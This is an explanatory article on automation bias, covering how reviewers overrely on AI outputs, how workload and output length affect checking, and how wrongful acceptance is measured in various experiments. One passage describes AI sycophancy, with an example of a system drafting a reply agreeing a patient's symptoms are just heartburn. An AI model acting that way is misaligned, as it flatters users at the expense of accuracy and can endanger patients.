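# Automation bias and overreliance on AI outputs: the effects of workload and output length

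## What automation bias is, and what load and length mean

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Psychologists described it in the 1990s while studying aircraft cockpits, and it is now relevant to anyone who checks the work of an AI system.

Suppose a family doctor has forty patient messages to answer one morning. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to generate text in reply to a prompt, has already drafted an answer to each. Thirty-six drafts are sound. Three contain a mistake, such as a dose from an old prescription. The fortieth is accurate but deals only with a refill, omitting the chest pain that the patient mentioned in passing. The doctor can send, correct or reject each draft. Researchers have run a trial on a very similar task.

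The doctor is the reviewer, the person who decides whether to accept, correct or reject an automated output. Sending a wrong draft is a wrongful acceptance. Sending the old dose is a commission error, which means acting on incorrect automated advice. Overlooking the chest pain is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. The wrong dose is visible in the draft, but the doctor can find the chest pain only by going back to the patient's message. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments, describes work by Matzen and colleagues in which people had more trouble noticing a target that the AI system had missed than noticing a false alarm.

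### Origins in aviation

In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attributed both errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement", or mental shortcut, "for vigilant information seeking and processing". They had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios where both kinds of error were possible. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach still used this definition in *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), a study of hiring software.

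*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the same research programme, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right.

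Out of 100 events, the aid gave no instruction on six and a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without an instruction, while students with no aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. On average, they estimated the aid's reliability at 81 to 82%, below the true figure of 94%, so overestimating its reliability can hardly explain their errors.

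Complacency is a related term for the reduced monitoring of automation that people trust to work, and it concerns where they direct their attention before anything goes wrong. Researchers disagree about how to separate it from automation bias. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, while Skitka and Mosier count the errors from both as automation bias. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey observed that researchers had mostly treated the two ideas separately, and proposed a single model based on attention. Skitka and Mosier's broader usage is more useful for reviewing text, because a single draft can lead to both kinds of error.

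Researchers also distinguish misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is relying on it too little, even where it would improve the result. These terms come largely from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley.

### Correct reliance and overreliance

Overreliance, the form of misuse that matters most for a reviewer, means accepting AI outputs more often than their correctness warrants. A high acceptance rate alone does not show overreliance. Suppose four of the forty drafts are wrong and the doctor sends 36 unchanged. If the doctor held back the four wrong drafts, the review was perfect. If the doctor held back four sound drafts, all four wrong ones went to patients. The acceptance rate is 90% in both cases. Accepting a sound draft is correct reliance, and a reviewer whose system is right nine times in ten ought to accept about nine drafts in ten. A better measure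 of overreliance is the rate of wrongful acceptance, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts. Calculating it requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

Overall accuracy can mislead in the same way. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, and students without it to 83.68. The aid was worth having, but it also led to errors that the other group almost never made. An airline that looked only at the totals would have missed those errors.

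Automation bias and overreliance overlap but are not the same. If a doctor checks a dose in an outdated reference book and then sends an incorrect AI draft, she has wrongly accepted the draft, but she did search for evidence. A doctor who sends forty drafts unread has shown automation bias, even if all forty happen to be right and no harm is done. Experimenters can seldom observe whether people search for evidence, so they usually count decisions instead. In the studies that Romeo and Conti collected, the most common measure was agreement with incorrect AI recommendations.

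Asking reviewers what they noticed is a poor substitute for counting what they changed. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach had 260 people choose job applicants with the help of scores from a supposed hiring algorithm. The people who were shown biased scores changed more of them than the others did, but about 60% of that group did not report any bias when the researchers asked directly.

### Four things called workload

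Writers on automation use "workload" for at least four conditions, and a busy morning in a clinic may contain all of them.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Case load | The number of outputs a reviewer must decide on in a session or shift | Forty drafts instead of ten |
| Competing tasks | Other work that needs attention during the review | A ringing phone, a patient in the room |
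| Time pressure | A limit on the time for each case that is shorter than the reviewer would choose | Thirty seconds for each draft |
| Cognitive load | The demand a task makes on attention and working memory | A draft about five drugs that interact |

These kinds of load can vary independently. Reviewing forty drafts over a free day is a heavy case load without time pressure, while reviewing one draft in thirty seconds is a light case load under high time pressure. A remedy for one kind may not help with another. For example, a quiet room removes the phone calls but doesn't make the drug interactions any easier to assess.

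Experiments often combine several kinds of load. The students in Skitka's experiment had to handle 100 events while doing a continuous joystick task, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds whether or not they had responded. Students with the automated aid found the work as difficult as those without it, and reported as much effort.

Romeo and Conti list high workload among the factors that reinforce overreliance, but the studies they cite for this involve different kinds of workload. In one, Zhang and colleagues had 23 people classify images and linked overreliance to the cognitive load of difficult decisions. In another, Alami and colleagues had 30 people run a simulated drone command post with several tasks at once. An effect in the first study would be weak evidence about what happens when a hospital gives its doctors more drafts.

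Cognitive load may be a more basic cause of automation bias than the number of tasks a person is doing. In a 2017 review that Romeo and Conti build on, Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, and that it follows cognitive load more closely than multitasking. They emphasized how hard it is to verify an output by checking it against a source, a test or one's own solution. If they are right, the number of tasks a doctor is handling matters mainly because it affects how much attention is left for verification.

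### Two effects of length

Output length is the amount of generated text, usually measured in words, that a reviewer must read to judge one case. A longer draft takes more time to read and generally makes more claims. When the time for each case is fixed, a longer draft therefore increases time pressure by leaving the reviewer less time for each claim.

Length may also influence a reviewer who has plenty of time. A long, orderly answer looks thorough, and the reviewer may take that appearance as evidence of care. Romeo and Conti, drawing on a review by Bertrand and colleagues, describe a completeness bias, in which longer explanations seem more plausible to people. Extra time would make the reading less of a burden, but it might not dispel an impression of thoroughness that a reviewer could form at a glance.

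A shorter explanation is not necessarily safer. Romeo and Conti also cite an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues on choosing antidepressants, in which simple explanations with little information misled clinicians the most when the recommendation was wrong. Both findings concern explanations that accompany a recommendation. In the doctor's queue, the doctor reviews the drafted reply itself, so the findings apply there only by analogy.

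### What generated text changes

The aid in the flight simulator gave one instruction at a time, and a user could check each one against the right gauge or the map. A paragraph from an LLM can make many statements, and no single check covers them all. Suppose a draft makes twelve statements and one is false. A doctor who checks three at random has a one in four chance of finding the false one. Otherwise, all three turn out to be true, and the doctor may trust the draft more without having caught the error.

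The false statement may also be hard to notice. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that AI systems may introduce subtle errors into text through hallucination, which means generating false content as though it were fact. They also describe sycophancy, the tendency to give answers that match a user's stated preferences at the expense of accuracy. For example, if a patient writes that their symptoms are surely just heartburn, an AI system might draft a reply that agrees.

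Reading a draft can also move the reviewer's own opinion. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted toward its suggestions in both what they wrote and what they believed. If something similar happens during review, a doctor who has finished reading a draft is no longer judging it fully independently.

### How common it is, and how it varies

There is no general rate of automation bias. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the bias persists with new AI tools, and that evidence for it in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. They also conclude that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. In the randomised experiment they feature most prominently, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took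 extra effort or when they thought well of AI.

Romeo and Conti covered experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. They identify trust and task complexity as the main influences, reinforced by workload and time pressure. They single out professional experience as the best protection, but it is far from complete. When Bond and colleagues gave 30 physicians wrong automated readings of electrocardiograms, accuracy fell from about 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows and from 86% to 27% among the other physicians.

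Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. They involved decisions about teachers' contracts, police incidents and mental health diagnoses, and people took advice that agreed with what they already believed and resisted advice that did not. Romeo and Conti object that this leaves out cases such as the radiologists who rated AI advice as poor and relied on it anyway. Their example shows that automation bias occurs among radiologists, but it does not explain why the police study found none. Still, people can resist advice in this way only if they already have an opinion, and a doctor who sees each patient's question and its drafted answer together may not have formed one.

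The two reviews disagree about accountability. Bengio and colleagues list it among the factors that affect automation bias, and mention greater accountability as a remedy that researchers have proposed outside AI. Romeo and Conti think it lacks empirical support. They rely on Lyell and Coiera's earlier judgement and on an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people selected job candidates. Stressing participants' responsibility did not make them check more, but telling them about possible system errors did. One experiment of that size is weak evidence against the idea.

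The total of 19,774 participants is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because some 9,000 of them come from a single study of aeroplane identification. A study of brain aneurysms had only nine radiologists. Romeo and Conti included only studies that focused on automation bias or overreliance, so the proportion of studies with a positive result does not estimate how often reviewers make mistakes at work. Most of the systems in these experiments produced a diagnosis, a score or a recommendation, which is more like the output of the flight simulator's aid than a queue of drafted letters.

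## Measuring wrongful acceptance

As a formula, the wrongful acceptance rate is:

wrongful acceptance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

Suppose a doctor reviews 200 AI-drafted letters to patients, of which 20 are wrong. She rejects 16 of the wrong letters and, by mistake, 18 of the 180 right ones. Her wrongful acceptance rate is 4 in 20, or 20%, but only 4 of the 166 letters she sends, or 2.4%, are wrong. Patients care about the second figure, but it depends heavily on how often the AI system makes mistakes. If the hospital buys a better system, fewer wrong letters may go out even if the doctor catches a smaller share of the mistakes that remain.

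In daily work a missed mistake may never be discovered, so both figures are unknown. Lists of known failures do not supply them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, had three LLMs label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, and counted an incident as overreliance when all three agreed. This gives a number of reported failures but not a rate, because there is no record of how many outputs people reviewed without incident. Experimenters avoid the problem by putting known mistakes, called planted errors, into the outputs.

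Generated text also makes it harder to decide what to count. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, an LLM's output can be partly correct, or can concern a question with no agreed answer. If a draft contains two false statements and the doctor corrects one before sending it, the wrongful acceptance rate is 100% by draft and 50% by statement, so researchers have to choose the unit before the review begins. They also have to check the drafts without planted mistakes, because the LLM may have made some of its own.

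Many studies report quantities other than wrongful acceptance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, and 13 reported overreliance, defined as accepting wrong advice. Eight reported an agreement fraction, the share of all decisions that match the AI's. Eight also reported a switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Like the acceptance rate, both fractions rise when people follow good advice. Trust questionnaires measure behaviour less directly, since people may report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

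### Comparison with unaided work

A reviewer who accepts a wrong output might have made the same mistake without the AI. For example, she may already believe that an old dose is still current. To measure the AI's effect, researchers need to know how the same people judge the same cases without it.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, made this comparison with nine radiologists and 20 brain scans. Commercial software had marked suspected aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). In ten scans, at least one mark was a false alarm, usually on a loop or funnel-shaped branch of a normal vessel. The other ten contained real aneurysms and no false marks. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the marks and once without. In each session, half the scans had marks,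 so that practice would not favour either condition.

The readers rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly not present) to 4 (aneurysm certainly present). The software had raised false alarms in ten places, so each group of three readers gave 30 ratings for those places. The three readers with less than a year of neuroradiology experience gave the lowest rating 19 times when working alone, but only seven times when they could see the software's marks. For three board-certified radiologists, the count fell from 18 to 14, a change small enough to be chance. Three specialist neuroradiologists gave the lowest rating 19 times in both conditions.

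The specialists had at least some doubt about 11 of the 30 false alarms with the marks in view, and 11 when they worked alone. The unaided readings are necessary because a researcher who saw only the aided ones might have blamed the software for these doubts. Normal vessels that resemble aneurysms can worry a careful reader with or without AI.

A reader who changes a rating from "certainly not" to "likely not present" is still rejecting the finding, so the shift in ratings shows the software's influence but not how many false alarms the readers accepted. Their recommendations come closer to showing a practical consequence. The inexperienced readers asked for a follow-up MRI scan at nine of the 30 places when working alone and at 21 with the software. The software's marks also helped them find all of the real aneurysms, up from 69% alone. Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the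 software misses an aneurysm, so the experiment covers only commission errors. Omission errors would be worth testing because many readers said they expected the software to miss little.

A gap of several weeks gives readers time to forget a case, but their judgment or habits may change in the meantime. Another approach is to ask for an unaided judgment just before showing the advice. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 doctors and final-year medical students classify recorded heart sounds, and used this approach with half of them. The experimenters made the AI's advice worse as the session went on. Accuracy fell for judgments made after the advice but did not change significantly for unaided judgments, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the fall.

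However, committing to an answer before seeing the advice may change how people treat it. Schlicker and colleagues included this step as a possible remedy for automation bias, but it did not improve performance in their experiment. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used a procedure of this kind. Most of the findings from those experiments therefore concern people who already had an answer, which a doctor reading a drafted reply may not.

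### Overturned judgments

Researchers who record a person's judgment both before and after the AI's advice can count negative consultations, in which the person changes a correct judgment to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. A negative consultation is stronger evidence of harm from the AI than a wrongful acceptance, because the person had the right answer before seeing the advice.

Researchers divide this count by different totals. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, divided it by all AI-assisted judgments in a pathology experiment and obtained about 7%. Suppose a reviewer judges 200 cases and the AI is wrong in 20 of them. Her own first answer is right in 16 of those 20, and she abandons it for the AI's answer in four. Her rate of negative consultations is then 2% of all cases, but 25% of the cases in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong.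 A more accurate AI system would lower the 2% even if she were just as likely to accept wrong advice, because she would see less of it.

The 25% is the complement of a measure called relative self-reliance, for which *Knowing About Knowing* gives the formula:

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept against wrong advice ÷ (correct answers kept + correct answers given up)

Here it is 12 ÷ 16, or 75%. A companion measure, relative AI reliance, covers cases in which the person starts out wrong and the AI is right. It is the share of those cases in which the person changes to the right answer. Both measures exclude cases in which the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer. The wrongful acceptance rate includes those cases, although the final answer doesn't show whether the reviewer deferred to the AI or just agreed with it.

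People also change their minds without any advice. A radiologist who reads the same scan twice, a month apart, will sometimes disagree with herself. Negative consultations start from correct judgments, so on a yes-or-no question every change is from right to wrong, and the count includes no changes from wrong to right to offset them. If reviewers overturn 12 of 100 correct judgments after wrong advice, and would have overturned 5 on a second look without advice, the advice accounts for only about 7. Researchers can make that subtraction only if people judge some of the cases twice unaided. Comparing total errors with and without AI, as the aneurysm study allows, avoids part of the problem, because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

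### Weight of advice

If the judgment is a number, researchers can measure how far it moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

A doctor who puts a patient's cancer risk at 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight ranges from 0, when the doctor ignores the advice, to 1, when the doctor adopts it. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which people gave advice an average weight of about 0.3, and a study of family doctors using AI to assess cancer risk in which the average was 0.54. They note that a weight of about 0.5 is generally reasonable when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the first estimate.

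A weight of 0.5 does not show whether the doctor was right to move her estimate toward the advice. If the true risk is 50%, she moved it too little, and if it is 30%, she should have kept her original estimate. Only the weight given to wrong advice is evidence of overreliance, so researchers have to calculate that weight separately.

The weight is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula's denominator is zero. This excludes every case where wrong AI advice matches a wrong first estimate. When the two are close, small changes produce extreme weights. For example, a doctor who moves from 49% to 52% after advice of 50% gets a weight of 3. Researchers often cut values off at 0 and 1, but this can hide cases where people moved past the advice or away from it.

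Rosbach and colleagues describe an alternative that always stays between 0 and 1. It divides the distance between the first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the advice. Because it uses only distances, it doesn't show whether the estimate moved toward the advice or away from it. If a doctor's first estimate is 30% and the advice is 50%, a final estimate of 35% scores 0.25, and so does one of 20%.

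All of this is hard to apply to a queue of letters, because there is no number halfway between a doctor's own reply and an AI's draft. For text, researchers mostly have to rely on acceptances and rejections.

### Different causes of the same rate

Two reviewers can wrongly accept the same share of outputs for different reasons. One may struggle to recognise errors, while the other recognises them well but hesitates to reject anything without strong evidence. Signal detection theory, a statistical model of decisions under uncertainty, can distinguish these reasons because it also uses the number of correct outputs each reviewer rejects.

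In this model, a wrong output is the signal, and rejecting it is a detection. Wrong outputs look more suspicious to the reviewer on average, but some look harmless, and some correct outputs look suspicious. The reviewer rejects an output when her suspicion passes a threshold.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the basic version of the model, in which suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both groups. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those centres. A positive c means the reviewer needs more evidence before rejecting, and so leans toward acceptance.

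Two rates are enough to calculate both quantities:

H, the hit rate = wrong outputs rejected ÷ all wrong outputs

F, the false-alarm rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The hit rate is 1 minus the wrongful acceptance rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. For the doctor with 200 drafts, H is 16/20, or 0.80, and F is 18/180, or 0.10. Her d′ is therefore 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12, and her c is 0.22.

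Suppose her workload increases and she rejects only 10 of the 20 wrong drafts. The number of right drafts she rejects shows what has changed.

| Condition | Wrong drafts rejected | Right drafts rejected | Wrongful acceptance | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low load | 16 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 20% | 89% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| High load, more reluctant to reject | 10 of 20 | 3 of 180 | 50% | 93.5% | 2.13 | 1.06 |
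| High load, worse at telling wrong from right | 10 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 50% | 86% | 1.28 | 0.64 |

If she rejects only three right drafts, her sensitivity (d′) is almost unchanged and her criterion (c) has risen. She can still tell right drafts from wrong ones, but she rejects fewer of both. If she still rejects 18 right drafts, her sensitivity has fallen. Her c also rises, although she treats right drafts exactly as before, because the wrong drafts now look more like the right ones. This moves the midpoint between the two groups, leaving her threshold further above it. A change in c is therefore poor evidence of a change in attitude when d′ has also changed.

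The reluctant reviewer has the highest overall accuracy, even though she accepts half of the wrong drafts. Because 180 drafts are right and only 20 are wrong, she gains more by accepting 15 more right drafts than she loses by accepting six more wrong ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion in this model is the natural logarithm of 180/20 divided by d′, or about 1.04, which is very close to hers.

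In a clinic, the two mistakes are seldom equally bad. Rejecting a sound draft wastes a few minutes on rewriting, while sending a wrong dose may injure someone. At low load, the doctor makes four wrongful acceptances and 18 needless rejections, compared with ten and three when she is reluctant to reject. The low-load pattern is better whenever a wrongful acceptance is more than 2.5 times as bad as a needless rejection. The pattern with lower sensitivity is worse than the low-load one however the two mistakes are weighted, because she makes more mistakes of one kind and no fewer of the other.

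Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied signal detection to ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and recognising deepfakes. They counted following correct advice as a hit, so their positive c means a tendency to reject advice, the opposite of its meaning here. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. Those pooled percentages give a d′ of about 0.43. People in these datasets distinguished poorly between good and bad advice, but they also took too little of it. People who discriminate poorly therefore do not always over-rely on AI, especially when they have already given their own answer.

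The formulas need an adjustment when a rate is 0 or 1, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With this adjustment, a reviewer who catches 20 of 20 wrong outputs has a hit rate of 20.5/21, or 0.98, while one who catches 5 of 5 has a hit rate of 5.5/6, or 0.92. If both reject 18 of 180 right outputs, their d′ values are about 3.25 and 2.65, although both caught every wrong output. Comparing d′ between reviewers therefore requires similar numbers of wrong outputs. The same study excluded "not sure" answers from the calculation. A clinic would have to decide whether to exclude drafts that a doctor passes to a colleague. If doctors pass on more of the difficult drafts when they are busy, excluding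 those drafts may inflate d′.

### Outputs accepted unread

Signal detection theory assumes that the reviewer examines every output, which is doubtful under a heavy case load. Suppose that the doctor's judgment stays exactly as it was at low load, but she waves through 37.5% of the drafts unread, chosen at random. She can reject only what she reads, so both of her rates shrink in the same proportion:

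H = 0.625 × 0.80 = 0.50

F = 0.625 × 0.10 = 0.0625

Wrongful acceptance is again 50%. Her ability to recognise errors and her willingness to reject did not change in the 125 drafts she read, but the formulas now give a d′ of about 1.53 and a c of about 0.77. An analyst who took these figures at face value would wrongly conclude that both had fallen.

The doctor's decisions alone cannot show why she accepted bad drafts, because they supply only two numbers, H and F, and there are three unknowns: her sensitivity, her criterion and the share of drafts she read. The cause matters because each one may need a different remedy. A reviewer who is reluctant to reject drafts might respond to a reminder of the harm a missed error can do, and one who can no longer tell good drafts from bad might need better means of verification. For a doctor who leaves three drafts in eight unread, a shorter queue would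 be the more obvious solution.

Researchers therefore also need a log of what the reviewer opened and for how long. They could use it to check whether the doctor skipped drafts at random. If she skips drafts that look routine, and those contain fewer mistakes, her wrongful acceptance rate will rise by less than calculated here.

### Recording how people check

Logs of time, clicks and pages opened measure how people check AI outputs, which is closer to automation bias than their decisions are. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports a personnel-selection experiment that shows what such logs can add and how hard they can be to interpret.

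The 93 participants, most of them psychology students, used a dashboard that rated ten applicants for a job. They had up to ten minutes to choose the best five, and then did the same for a second job. The experimenters planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. The opening screen showed the ratings and a few keywords, which were enough to make a quick choice, but participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' individual profiles. Further pages held transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot.

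Participants who opened more detailed profile pages tended to select more of the suitable applicants. The correlation between the two counts was 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the chatbot transcripts, the correlations were between 0.12 and 0.23. These figures do not prove that checking caused the better choices, since an able or interested participant might both open more pages and judge applicants well.

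The experimenters also tested the effect of warning a randomly chosen group that the dashboard could make mistakes. In the first task, the warned group opened about 15 detailed profile pages on average, compared with eight in the control group. Their choices were not measurably better, as they picked 4.39 of the five suitable applicants, against 4.10. In the second task, they spent twice as long on the chatbot transcripts, which could not reveal the planted errors, and again chose no better than the control group. They still rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 on a five-point scale compared with 3.72. The task was easy enough that every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement.

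Verification and wrongful acceptance are separate measures, because a reviewer can open the right page and overlook the mistake on it, or spend her effort on irrelevant pages. The score in this experiment makes the two harder to link, because a participant who picked four suitable applicants might have missed a planted error or misjudged someone the dashboard had rated correctly.

Time is the most ambiguous of the three records. In the first task, the warned group opened more detailed pages but spent an average of 121 seconds on the main profile pages, against 234 for the unwarned group, although people varied so much that the difference in time may be due to chance. Participants who saw a single overall score for each applicant left the opening screen after 106 seconds, while those who saw three separate ratings stayed for 181. Kupfer and colleagues could not say whether the single score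 was too uninformative to hold people's attention or just quicker to read. The same difficulty arises with generated text whenever drafts differ in length. A log is easier to interpret if it also records whether the reviewer opened the source that contradicts the planted error.

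## Why reviewers check less when checking costs more

Checking an AI output takes time and effort, and most checks find nothing wrong. One explanation of overreliance is that reviewers weigh the effort of a check against what it is likely to achieve, and skip it when it doesn't seem worth the trouble. On this cost-benefit account, a reviewer checks when:

p × d × V > k

Whether a check is worth the time it takes depends on the chance that the output is wrong, the chance that the check would reveal the error, and the value of catching it. Suppose one AI draft in ten is wrong, and a doctor's one-minute check catches four errors in five. She then catches one error per 12.5 minutes of checking. If the AI system improves until only one draft in fifty is wrong, she catches one per 62.5 minutes. A better system therefore gives her less reason to check, and she may accept a larger share of the errors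 that remain.

The value in this formula is the value to the reviewer. The doctor spends time checking the dose, but the patient suffers most of the harm if it is wrong. The check can therefore be worth making for the patient and still seem to the doctor like a poor use of time.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this account, which they took from behavioural economics, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that overreliance is a strategic choice, often an unconscious one, rather than an inevitable result of how people think. Relying on the AI takes almost no effort. They expected people to do the task themselves or verify the AI's answer more often when that became easier or more rewarding.

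### Mazes of different difficulty

Across five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 online workers solve mazes with a simulated AI system. Each maze had four exits, and the system suggested one. Its suggestions were right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests, so participants had no particular reason to trust its judgment over their own. Someone guessing at random would accept a wrong suggestion 25% of the time.

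In the first study, 340 people worked on easy, medium or hard mazes. Half saw only the system's suggested exit, while the others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could find the error by following the path. Those who saw only the suggestion accepted wrong suggestions more often on medium mazes than on easy ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but people who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions on hard ones.

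Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected this result for easy and hard mazes, because a highlighted path saves little work on a maze that people can solve at a glance. They had also predicted a benefit on medium mazes but did not find one. They suggest that the medium mazes were not hard enough, but their account does not specify in advance how hard a task has to be for the benefit to appear.

A second study tested an explanation that took more work to follow. Another 170 people received the same path as written directions, one word for each step. They accepted more wrong exits than people with the highlighted path, on both medium and hard mazes, and did no better than people with no explanation.

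The researchers then made the errors as obvious as they could by turning the highlighted path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. This is a very small group, and the colour change comes close to labelling the mistake. An AI system that could reliably mark its own errors could usually correct them instead.

The effect of difficulty alone does not show that people were choosing to save effort. Someone might try hard to solve a large maze, fail, and accept the suggestion because they had no better answer. In a study of payment, 114 people did hard mazes and earned one cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong exits at the higher rate. Since the same people did equally hard mazes at both rates, they must have accepted at least some of the wrong exits at one cent because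 they made less effort than they could have.

In the last study, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits but also seeing an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find the amount at which each person valued the two options equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions. That difference was worth less than two cents, so the experiment measured preferences over very small amounts of money and effort.

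The mazes had no consequences outside the experiment, and some participants enjoyed them. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that open-ended generated text often has no single correct answer. Even so, the written directions resemble an LLM's output more closely than a coloured line does. The researchers also use the effort of checking to explain why an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations. Participants in that experiment answered reading comprehension questions, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article about the maze experiments, Vasconcelos observes that few existing explanation techniques make verification much easier than doing the task by hand.

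### Verification complexity

Human-factors researchers long believed that automation bias occurs only when people are multitasking. The students in Skitka's flight simulator study fit this view because checking a gauge took their attention away from the joystick.

Lyell and Coiera (2017) challenged this view in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, which reviewed 40 studies published between 1983 and 2015. They recorded whether participants had more than one task, and rated how complex it was to verify the automation in each task. When they found automation bias in participants who had only one task, that task typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the automation was highly complex to verify.

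A pilot can check an instruction about a gauge by comparing one reading with one statement, but a doctor checking a suggested diagnosis has to find the relevant symptoms and test results, keep them in mind, and compare how well they fit several possible diseases. Checking takes more effort when the check is complex or when the reviewer has a second task, so the cost-benefit account predicts less checking in either situation.

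Reviewing a drafted letter is often this kind of demanding single task. A dose may be only a few characters long, but to check it the doctor has to find the current prescription, and perhaps also the test result that led a colleague to change the dose.

The evidence for this explanation has gaps. Only six of the 40 studies came from health care, and few reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition. The tasks also differed in many ways besides verification complexity, so comparing the studies cannot isolate its effect. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested this directly in an experiment with medication alerts and found, contrary to expectations, that neither task complexity nor interruptions affected the number of automation bias errors. However, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases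 Prescribing Errors*, linked less checking to more mistakes.

### The cost of correcting an error

A reviewer who finds an error still has to act on it. Accepting a draft may take one click, while rejecting it may mean writing a new letter. This extra work can discourage people from rejecting an output even after they have looked at it.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2026) tested the effect of a small extra burden of this kind in the experiment with 2,784 online workers that Bengio and colleagues feature. Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The experimenters had prepared the figures themselves, and modelled the planted errors on mistakes LLMs had made with similar tables.

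All participants reviewed the same ten tables. A randomly chosen half had to type the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. The experimenters also independently varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether participants could earn a bonus. They measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

Participants who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones but also mistakenly rejected fewer correct ones. In signal detection terms, this looks like a higher criterion for rejecting a figure. Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to avoid the extra work as weak.

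Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the typing requirement, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. The requirement may have helped some people discover that the AI's figure was right, because they had to look in the table for the correct figure before they could type it. Accepting a few more wrong figures in exchange for rejecting fewer correct ones might be harmless for emissions data, but it would be a bad trade for drug doses.

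Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that could only be found by understanding the reporting rules. This pattern fits the idea of verification complexity, since reviewers can find a confused digit just by comparing it with the table. The study had no group working unaided, so the results do not show how much automation bias contributed to the missed errors.

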